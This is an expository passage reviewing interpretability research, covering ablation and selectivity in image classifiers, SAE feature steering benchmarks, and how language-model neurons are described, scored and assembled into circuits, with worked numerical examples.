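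Ablation could show whether dominance is a reasonable stand-in for importance. Researchers could replace the activations of features from each quarter of the dominance ranking with their averages, which would preserve constant contributions, and measure how much the model's loss rises. They would also need to make random changes of the same size to check that the effect depends on the features' directions. If replacing dominant features' activations raised the loss much more than the random changes did, weighting by dominance would be justified. Weighting the ranking scores by the measured effects would then show whether the 2.3-point gap concerns features that the model relies on or mostly features that are merely large.

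## Units that respond to a concept and units that change the output

Neither dominance nor a description score measures whether the network's output depends on a feature. Years before SAEs became common, researchers argued about whether units in image classifiers that respond to a concept also affect the output, and their answers depended heavily on how they measured a unit's effect.

### Class selectivity in image classifiers

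Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires only on bedrooms has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

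Morcos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely mainly on selective units by switching off units one at a time in three networks and measuring how much the loss rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and the increase in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In an 11-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. The researchers warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

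The negative correlation may partly come from pooling the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing a unit from an early layer did more damage, so pooling would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Within each of the later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit is monosemantic. A unit that fired equally on 20 unrelated ImageNet classes, and on none of the other 980, would have a selectivity of 0.96. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and they acknowledge that selectivity for features such as fur or wheels could give different results.

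### Overall accuracy and the worst-hit class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Switching off that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

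Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, but found that it is a good predictor of the drop for the worst-affected class. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that removing a bed unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing an edge detector lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points. Averaged over all 365 classes, the bed unit's effect is about 0.05 points, so the edge detector is nearly four times as important for overall accuracy. But the bed unit is 100 times as important when measured by the drop for the worst-affected class. Selective units tend to resemble the bed unit, so whether they look important depends largely on the choice of accuracy measure.

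Looking for the worst-hit of 365 classes can also produce chance results, because some class always comes last. Each class had only 200 test images, so a single image changes its accuracy by half a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues therefore switched off random directions for comparison, and this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than switching off real units did. The classes that lost the most accuracy also tended to match what the unit responded to. A simple model given a unit's selectivity for each class correctly predicted the worst-hit class in 38% of cases, far more often than chance.

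### Training against selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to use it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training loss that penalized the units' average selectivity.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy near its original level. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks, even at the weakest setting in the Tiny ImageNet network.

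The networks could have passed this test by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combination they could find, and that was less selective too. Their experiment is good evidence that these classifiers can work with much less selectivity than they normally learn. It doesn't show that an ordinary classifier doesn't use its selective units, because training with the penalty produces a different network. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit could be essential to its own network even if another network recognises bedrooms without one.

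### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average, and the OpenAI team used this as the baseline for its GPT-2 ablation score. Resampling ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another randomly chosen input.

Two invented units show how much the kinds of ablation can differ in effect. A sparse unit has an activation of 10 on a tenth of all tokens and 0 on the rest. A steady unit is always active, with activations spread evenly between 4 and 6. The table gives the average squared change that each kind of ablation makes to each unit's activation.

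| Ablation | Sparse unit | Steady unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 25.3 |
| Mean | 9 | 0.33 |
| Resampling | 18 | 0.67 |

Zero ablation disturbs the steady unit more than the sparse one, but the other two methods disturb the sparse unit far more. Most of what zero ablation removes from the steady unit is a constant 5, which can act as a fixed offset for later layers. The steady unit could therefore look important even if its variation between 4 and 6 carried no information.

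Mean ablation avoids that problem, but it holds the sparse unit at 1 on every token, a value the unit never takes on its own. This may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation when they removed many channels from their CIFAR-10 classifier. They used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments.

Resampling uses only activations that really occur, but puts them in the wrong places. A unit for French might fire in the middle of a German sentence, so the measured damage includes the harm from a false signal as well as the loss of a true one. The result also varies from draw to draw, and a few draws from a unit that rarely fires may contain no false signals.

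Zero ablation suits shrinking a network by deleting units, since a deleted unit contributes nothing. Mean or resampling ablation is better for testing whether a unit's changes across inputs carry information that the network uses.

### Two units that do the same job

All three methods can miss a unit that has a duplicate. Suppose two units each output 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, and a later layer treats a passage as French if their total exceeds 0.5. The model answers 90% of questions about French passages correctly. Setting either unit to zero leaves the total at 1, so accuracy stays at 90%. If both are set to zero, the total is 0 and accuracy falls to 20%. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore give each an importance of zero, even though ablating both lowers accuracy by 70 percentage points.

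Leavitt and Morcos give this as a reason to distrust single-unit ablation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a classifier withstood damage partly because several units represented the same features. Such duplication may also have affected the dispute about selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up to Morcos and colleagues' study got the same result when removing units one at a time, but removing many at once suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

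Removing units in groups solves the problem if researchers can guess which units belong together. Zhou and colleagues built up groups by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five such units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had almost no effect. Testing every group is impractical because an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs alone.

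Steering leads to the opposite conclusion about the two French units. Raising either one to 1 on an English passage makes the later layer treat the passage as French, so each unit is sufficient for the effect even though neither is necessary. If the later layer's threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, both units would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone, so both conclusions would reverse.

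| Later layer's threshold | Remove one unit from French text | Turn on one unit in English text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No change | Text treated as French |
| 1.5 | French no longer recognised | No change |

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behavior, and steering tests whether changing that unit alone is enough to produce the behavior. A unit can pass either test and fail the other.

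### Steering compared with simple baselines

For SAE features, most of the recent evidence comes from steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, gives a model everyday instructions while steering it towards a concept. A language model then rates from 0 to 2 how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a feature gets no credit for adding the concept if the output becomes incoherent or ignores the instruction.

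*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints the benchmark's results for two layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B, including the following.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, takes the layer's average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts its average on texts without it, and steers along the result. It still did better than SAE features on layer 20, though the two were close on layer 31. Unlike SAE training, it needs examples labelled with the concept. The comparison with prompting is also rather harsh, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

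### Ninety autoencoders compared

Even if SAEs steer poorly on average, those with more interpretable features might steer better than the rest. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs. They trained 30 on each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820.

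They scored 100 features from each SAE in two ways. For interpretability, a language model described the feature and then predicted which of 14 new passages would activate it. For usefulness, they steered with the feature and applied the *AxBench* ratings. Ten of the 14 passages were random, so for a rare feature, predicting that no passage would activate it would be correct about 71% of the time. Differences in the interpretability score are therefore smaller than its scale suggests.

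Wang and colleagues compared the two averages with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The version they used also corrects for ties. Across the 4,005 pairs formed from 90 SAEs, the correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two scores agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. The correlation weakened as more features were active.

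| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each of these correlations comes from 15 SAEs across three language models, and only the first differs significantly from zero. The decline is plausible, but the individual values are very uncertain.

Comparing SAEs by their average scores can't show whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better. Suppose one SAE has two features, with interpretability and steering scores of (0.7, 0.20) and (0.9, 0.10), and another has two with scores of (0.8, 0.25) and (1.0, 0.15). The second SAE has higher averages on both measures, yet within each SAE the more interpretable feature steers worse. Wang and colleagues measured both scores on the same features, so they could have compared the scores feature by feature, which would have been more useful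 for choosing a feature. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weak negative correlation between description scores and causal effects.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues had already suggested that people were steering with the wrong features. They start from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. This gives a list of the tokens that the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged. They calculate two scores from the top 20 tokens.

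The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and follow the highest-ranked token from the list:

output score = change in (1 − r/V) × p

Here r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability.

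One feature in layer 8 fires on words like "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering has no clear effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produces a sentence about a girl with messy hair, though too much steering reduces the text to "hair hair hair". Across features sampled from every layer of two Gemma models, those in early layers typically had high input scores, those in late layers typically had high output scores, and few had both.

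The input score measures whether a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it, so it doesn't establish that features with clear meanings steer badly. A feature that fired on every mention of a cat and promoted "cute" would score 0, even though a short description could predict its activity perfectly.

Filtering features by output score improved steering. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 on *AxBench*, close to LoRA's 0.602. Arad and colleagues describe improvements of two to three times, but their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 on this layer, well above the 0.191 that *AxBench* had reported, so filtering itself roughly doubled the score. On layer 31, filtering raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filter also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the published scores for LoRA and the other methods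 cover all the concepts.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different filter. They amplify a feature and measure how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes, in either direction. On Gemma-2-2B, their filter raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while the output score raised it to 0.233. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but their scores for the three models give about 30%. The larger figure seems to be the difference between the two filters' percentage gains over unfiltered features. They also tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours their filter.

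They report a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering from filtering. They claim this means the link between interpretability and steering disappears among features chosen this way, but percentage gain doesn't measure how well the chosen features steer. If filtering raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25, the first steers better both before and after, but the second has the larger percentage gain. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much filtering helps, but leaves open whether it predicts steering among the chosen features.

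### Descriptions built from outputs

A steering test also depends on the feature's description, since the judge looks for the described concept in the text. If the description covers only what activates the feature, the judge may be looking for the wrong concept. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three kinds of evidence for writing descriptions: the texts that activate a feature most, the tokens its direction promotes under the logit lens, and the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified.

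They tested each description against both what activates the feature and how the feature changes the output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, each produced by steering with a different feature, and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

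For SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for the logit lens and 55% for amplification. Descriptions based on activating texts did better than both on the input test. Giving the describing model both activating texts and promoted tokens raised the pass rate on the input test by about ten percentage points. Part of that gain may come from length, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. The test also does little to penalise broad descriptions, because a description passes if its sentences activate the feature more on average than the neutral sentences do.

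Looking at both what activates a feature and what it promotes in the output can reveal a role that neither shows alone. One feature fires in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, they judged 41% to be similar and 13% to have no clear relation. In the rest, one description was a broader version of the other, or the two described complementary aspects.

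Knowing which tokens a seemingly dead feature promotes can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired in a public database and built prompts from the tokens those features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token. So some seemingly dead features can fire, but firing on such odd inputs is weak evidence that the model uses them in ordinary text.

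In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues also gave the connection between a feature's input and output its own score. Their AI agent describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. The input score requires that prompts matching the first description activate the feature and that closely related prompts don't. The output score adds up the promoted tokens that the second description covers and subtracts the suppressed tokens that it wrongly includes. A language model rates the third description from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at about 0.8 with those of two researchers on 40 features.

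Of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B, 215 had acceptable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of those features. Usually the meanings were related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. In 7%, Liu and colleagues found no connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 70.7% depends on how strictly one defines the same meaning, since another rater might call tourism and holiday destinations a single topic. Even so, a description of what activates a feature often doesn't cover what the feature promotes.

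Liu and colleagues also used their descriptions to choose features for steering. The features they chose scored 23.2% higher than unfiltered features and 30.5% higher than features chosen by output score, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. By these figures, features chosen by output score did about 6% worse than unfiltered ones, so the output score's earlier success may depend on the model or the cut-off.

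### What a low steering score can mean

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial defence of SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, instead of having a language model describe them. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all features.

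On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score made little difference. So features chosen for what they respond to can steer well if their labels are good, and poor labels probably caused some of the earlier failures. SAEs with low and high L0 also steered about equally well. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' table, which shows how interpretability and steering vary together rather than how well the SAEs steer.

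The near-tie with LoRA is less secure because Jørgensen and Hansen did not test LoRA with the new labels. Prompting also did better with those labels, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The results also include only the best matches, so they show what the clearest features can do rather than what a typical feature does.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". A strength high enough to change the topic can push a layer into states that never occur in ordinary text, and the repeated "school" and "hair" look like results of this. A feature that fails at such strengths may still do something useful at normal ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amount for every feature. This makes features easier to compare but doesn't guarantee the activations are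 realistic.

A feature can also matter to the model even if steering with it has little effect on the output. The "primary" feature is in layer 8, and later layers may combine it with other evidence before it affects the output, as the French units with a threshold of 1.5 do. Raising it alone would then do little, even if the model needed it to understand a passage about primary schools. Ablating it on such passages would test whether the model needs it, but Wang and colleagues measured usefulness only by steering. A feature that steers poorly can also still be used as a detector, for example to flag requests for passwords, as long as it fires when it should.

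## Language-model neurons scored again in 2025 and 2026

Steering and ablation research on language models has mostly used SAE features, because much of the field had given up on neurons. In 2023, the OpenAI team found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, and the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 with a human rater. Neither result measured the neurons' effects on the output. From late 2025, researchers began to score neurons by those effects and to describe the neurons of newer models with better tools. Many neurons looked interpretable under these scores.

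### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour of a model. Arora and colleagues at Transluce compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference, m, as the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one.

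One test of a circuit fixed all units outside it at their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. A second test fixed the circuit's own units and let the rest operate normally.

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with nothing running) / (m of the full model − m with nothing running)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit running − m with nothing running) / (m of the full model − m with nothing running)

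A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with every unit fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. If the rest of the model gives 3.2 instead, completeness is 0.8, which means the circuit omits units that can do the same job.

Earlier studies had found that neurons need much larger circuits than SAE features do, partly because those studies counted the MLP's outputs as neurons. These outputs are the 4,096 numbers that a layer adds to the residual stream, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, one for each of the layer's 14,336 hidden units, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. The difference can be so large because a single neuron can affect many outputs. If it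 writes equally to all 4,096, a circuit of activations needs one unit to capture its whole effect, while a circuit of outputs needs about 3,700 to capture 90% of it.

The rest of the gap came from the search. Ablating every unit separately takes too long, so researchers rank units by an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of each unit's influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two versions of a sentence, and the result can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which takes one gradient through a copy of the model where the nonlinear steps are replaced with linear ones that give the same result on that sentence. RelP also corrects for double counting in multiplication. When 3 is multiplied by 3 to give 9, multiplying each number by its gradient credits each with 9, or 18 in total. RelP halves each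 credit so that the total is 9.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. The final test always used the original model, so RelP could improve the scores only by finding better sets of neurons. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons was therefore due to a poor method of choosing them.

This is strong evidence, but only about a narrow behaviour. The sentences follow four templates, and m compares only two forms of a verb, so a circuit could score well even if it badly distorted the rest of the model's prediction.

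Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted the 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering each group changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the group about states in general. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, by contrast, swapping a single neuron had never changed the answer. The six groups look tidy partly because of selection, since they leave out 234 of the 257 neurons.

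### Neuron poles

Unlike neurons in GPT-2, each neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second sum u. Its activation is roughly g × u when the gate is well above zero, and close to zero when the gate is well below zero. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

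Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a reason to treat the poles as separate units. Let G and U be the neuron's two lists of input weights. A small change in the input affects the activation most along the direction

uG + gU

When u and g are equal, this points along U + G. When they are equal in size but only u is negative, it points along U − G. The dot product of these two directions is |U|² − |G|², which is zero if U and G have the same length. The poles then respond to unrelated patterns in the input, and they also push the output in opposite directions.

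Splitting neurons this way can raise description scores, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a neuron's two poles fire equally often and equally strongly, each on one rare concept. A description of the positive pole then has a correlation of 1 with that pole and about 0.71 with the whole neuron. Splitting alone therefore could not turn a typical score of 0.15 into a good one. Scoring both poles together also can't explain GPT-2's low scores, because its activation function never outputs a value below about −0.17, so its neurons hardly have a negative pole.

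Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting whole neurons would give very different figures. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have two poles with one main job each, and a rater who ignored the sign would usually find two jobs in each of those neurons.

Cammarata also warns that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, on depth in the network and on "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, one neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, which is a looser standard than having one job.

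Whether a neuron counts as having one meaning or several often depends on how one treats what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata would count this as one job that expanded. But if the three triggers were equally common and equally strong, predictions from a description that named only one of them would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the neuron's activity. Someone who saw only examples from the trained neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. The training history explains how the neuron acquired its meanings, but a person predicting its activity still has to know all three.

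### Removing weak activations and simulating strong ones

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

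Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations into groups, which they call modes, according to which other neurons drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A mode depends on how the network uses a neuron as well as on which texts activate it, so texts that look unrelated can share a mode. They still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

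AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested whether these were useful. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron.

The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation would bring it back to 2.02. Recovering 73% of that 0.08 lowers the loss to about 2.04, which undoes 58% of the full damage. The test also covers only strong activations, the range that Tigges and colleagues found easiest to describe. Within that range, it is still more demanding than most description scores because it requires a prediction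 for each token and checks the effect on the output.

A small average rise in loss can also hide a large effect on one ability, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed a bed unit from an image classifier. Some weak activity seems to matter for grammar. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines certain neurons with smooth nonlinear functions, where a negative total produces only a small activation. Zeroing only those negative totals in a small subset of neurons disrupted the model's grammar, while control interventions did not.

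### Whether random text is too easy a comparison

Random passages rarely resemble those that activate a neuron, so an overly broad description can score well against them. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose its description were "US states", and 4% of random passages mentioned some other state. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, a judge who applied this description perfectly would be 98% accurate. If the non-activating passages were all about Utah or Kansas, accuracy would fall to 50%. The description "Colorado" would do well on both tests, unless many of the activating passages were about tornadoes.

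High accuracy on a balanced test is also weak evidence that a description works well on ordinary text. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that strongly activate the neuron and 95% of those that don't, and the neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

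The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence that descriptions are specific. The simulation result is better evidence, because a description that is too broad would make the simulator predict strong activations on the wrong tokens. In another test, text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions can lead a writer to text that activates the neuron, but not that they are specific. Given the overly broad description "US states", a writer could still mention Colorado and activate a Colorado neuron. Testing neurons on passages about closely related topics would measure specificity directly, as Liu and colleagues did for SAE features.

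### Reading what a neuron adds

All these descriptions start from the text that activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret a neuron's write direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers.

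A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to estimate how later layers usually transform a direction before it affects the output. The logit lens skips that step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that averaging is weakened by positions with very noisy gradients. They improve the readings by fitting a separate table to each cluster of similar activity and mostly discarding the poor clusters.

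Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, looks mixed when judged by its inputs but adds a single name to the output. Its activation is negative in both the password-cracker prompt and the Gospel prompt, so it subtracts its write direction. The published description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

Descriptions based on the neuron's inputs and on its output would also get different scores. If the neuron fired equally often and equally strongly on the two topics, and on nothing else, a description that named only password tools would have a correlation of about 0.71. "Fires when the next word is John" is a simple description of the output and covers both topics, but it could be too broad to describe when the neuron fires. If the neuron fired in only a quarter of the places where "John" comes next, that description would have a correlation of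 about 0.5.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for superposition because a neuron that served both French and chess by writing a mixture of the two directions would push the output towards chess whenever it fired on French. Such mixtures seem to be rare, at least among effects that the lens can detect.

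The figure counts cases rather than neurons, and it concerns concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. A neuron could also write one readable direction that later layers use for different purposes in different contexts. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and neither confirms the other.

In other experiments from the same work, neurons' outputs usually keep roughly the same meaning when moved to different layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This supports the possibility that the single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL failed because the model's output depended on many coherent neurons.

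Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because one or a few neurons had to cover a category as broad as harmful text. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

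### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The arithmetic works if the shared expert has 512 neurons, as in the closely related Qwen 3.5 model, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%.

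The 18% may overstate how many neurons are needed, because it includes every neuron in the shared expert, however weak. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% limited the rise in loss to 2.9%. The model is sparse by any of these counts, but 12% is about 1.5 times the 7.8% in the original comparison.

inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no router and every token uses every neuron. In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose.

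| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Despite the post's title, these numbers are compatible with the claim that most poles have one job. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each of them perfectly clear. But the high counts make it hard to explain a prediction by reading all the neurons behind it. They also show how much the 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement leave out. Those circuits preserve one choice between two words, while inneratom-ai's test preserves nearly all of the model's ability to predict text.

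The router may also make expert neurons look cleaner than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent cleanness in these two models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

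### From grammar to complex behaviour

The texts used for testing matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also on LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) calls the work interesting and well thought through but asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from. People want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so testingthewaters would like tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes testing whether an explanation tells someone more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. This is a fair challenge for the "John" neuron, because anyone who reads a question about the author of the fourth Gospel can guess that "John" comes next.

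Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give some idea of how far small groups of neurons go on broader text. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and looked for groups that kept occurring together. Then they tested the groups on ten million further prompts. A group had to pass three tests, each based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original:

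- removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7)
- removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers also does so
- keeping the group while removing nearly all the others leaves the prediction almost unchanged (at most 0.2)

The exceptions to "nearly all" are a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts, which always stay on.

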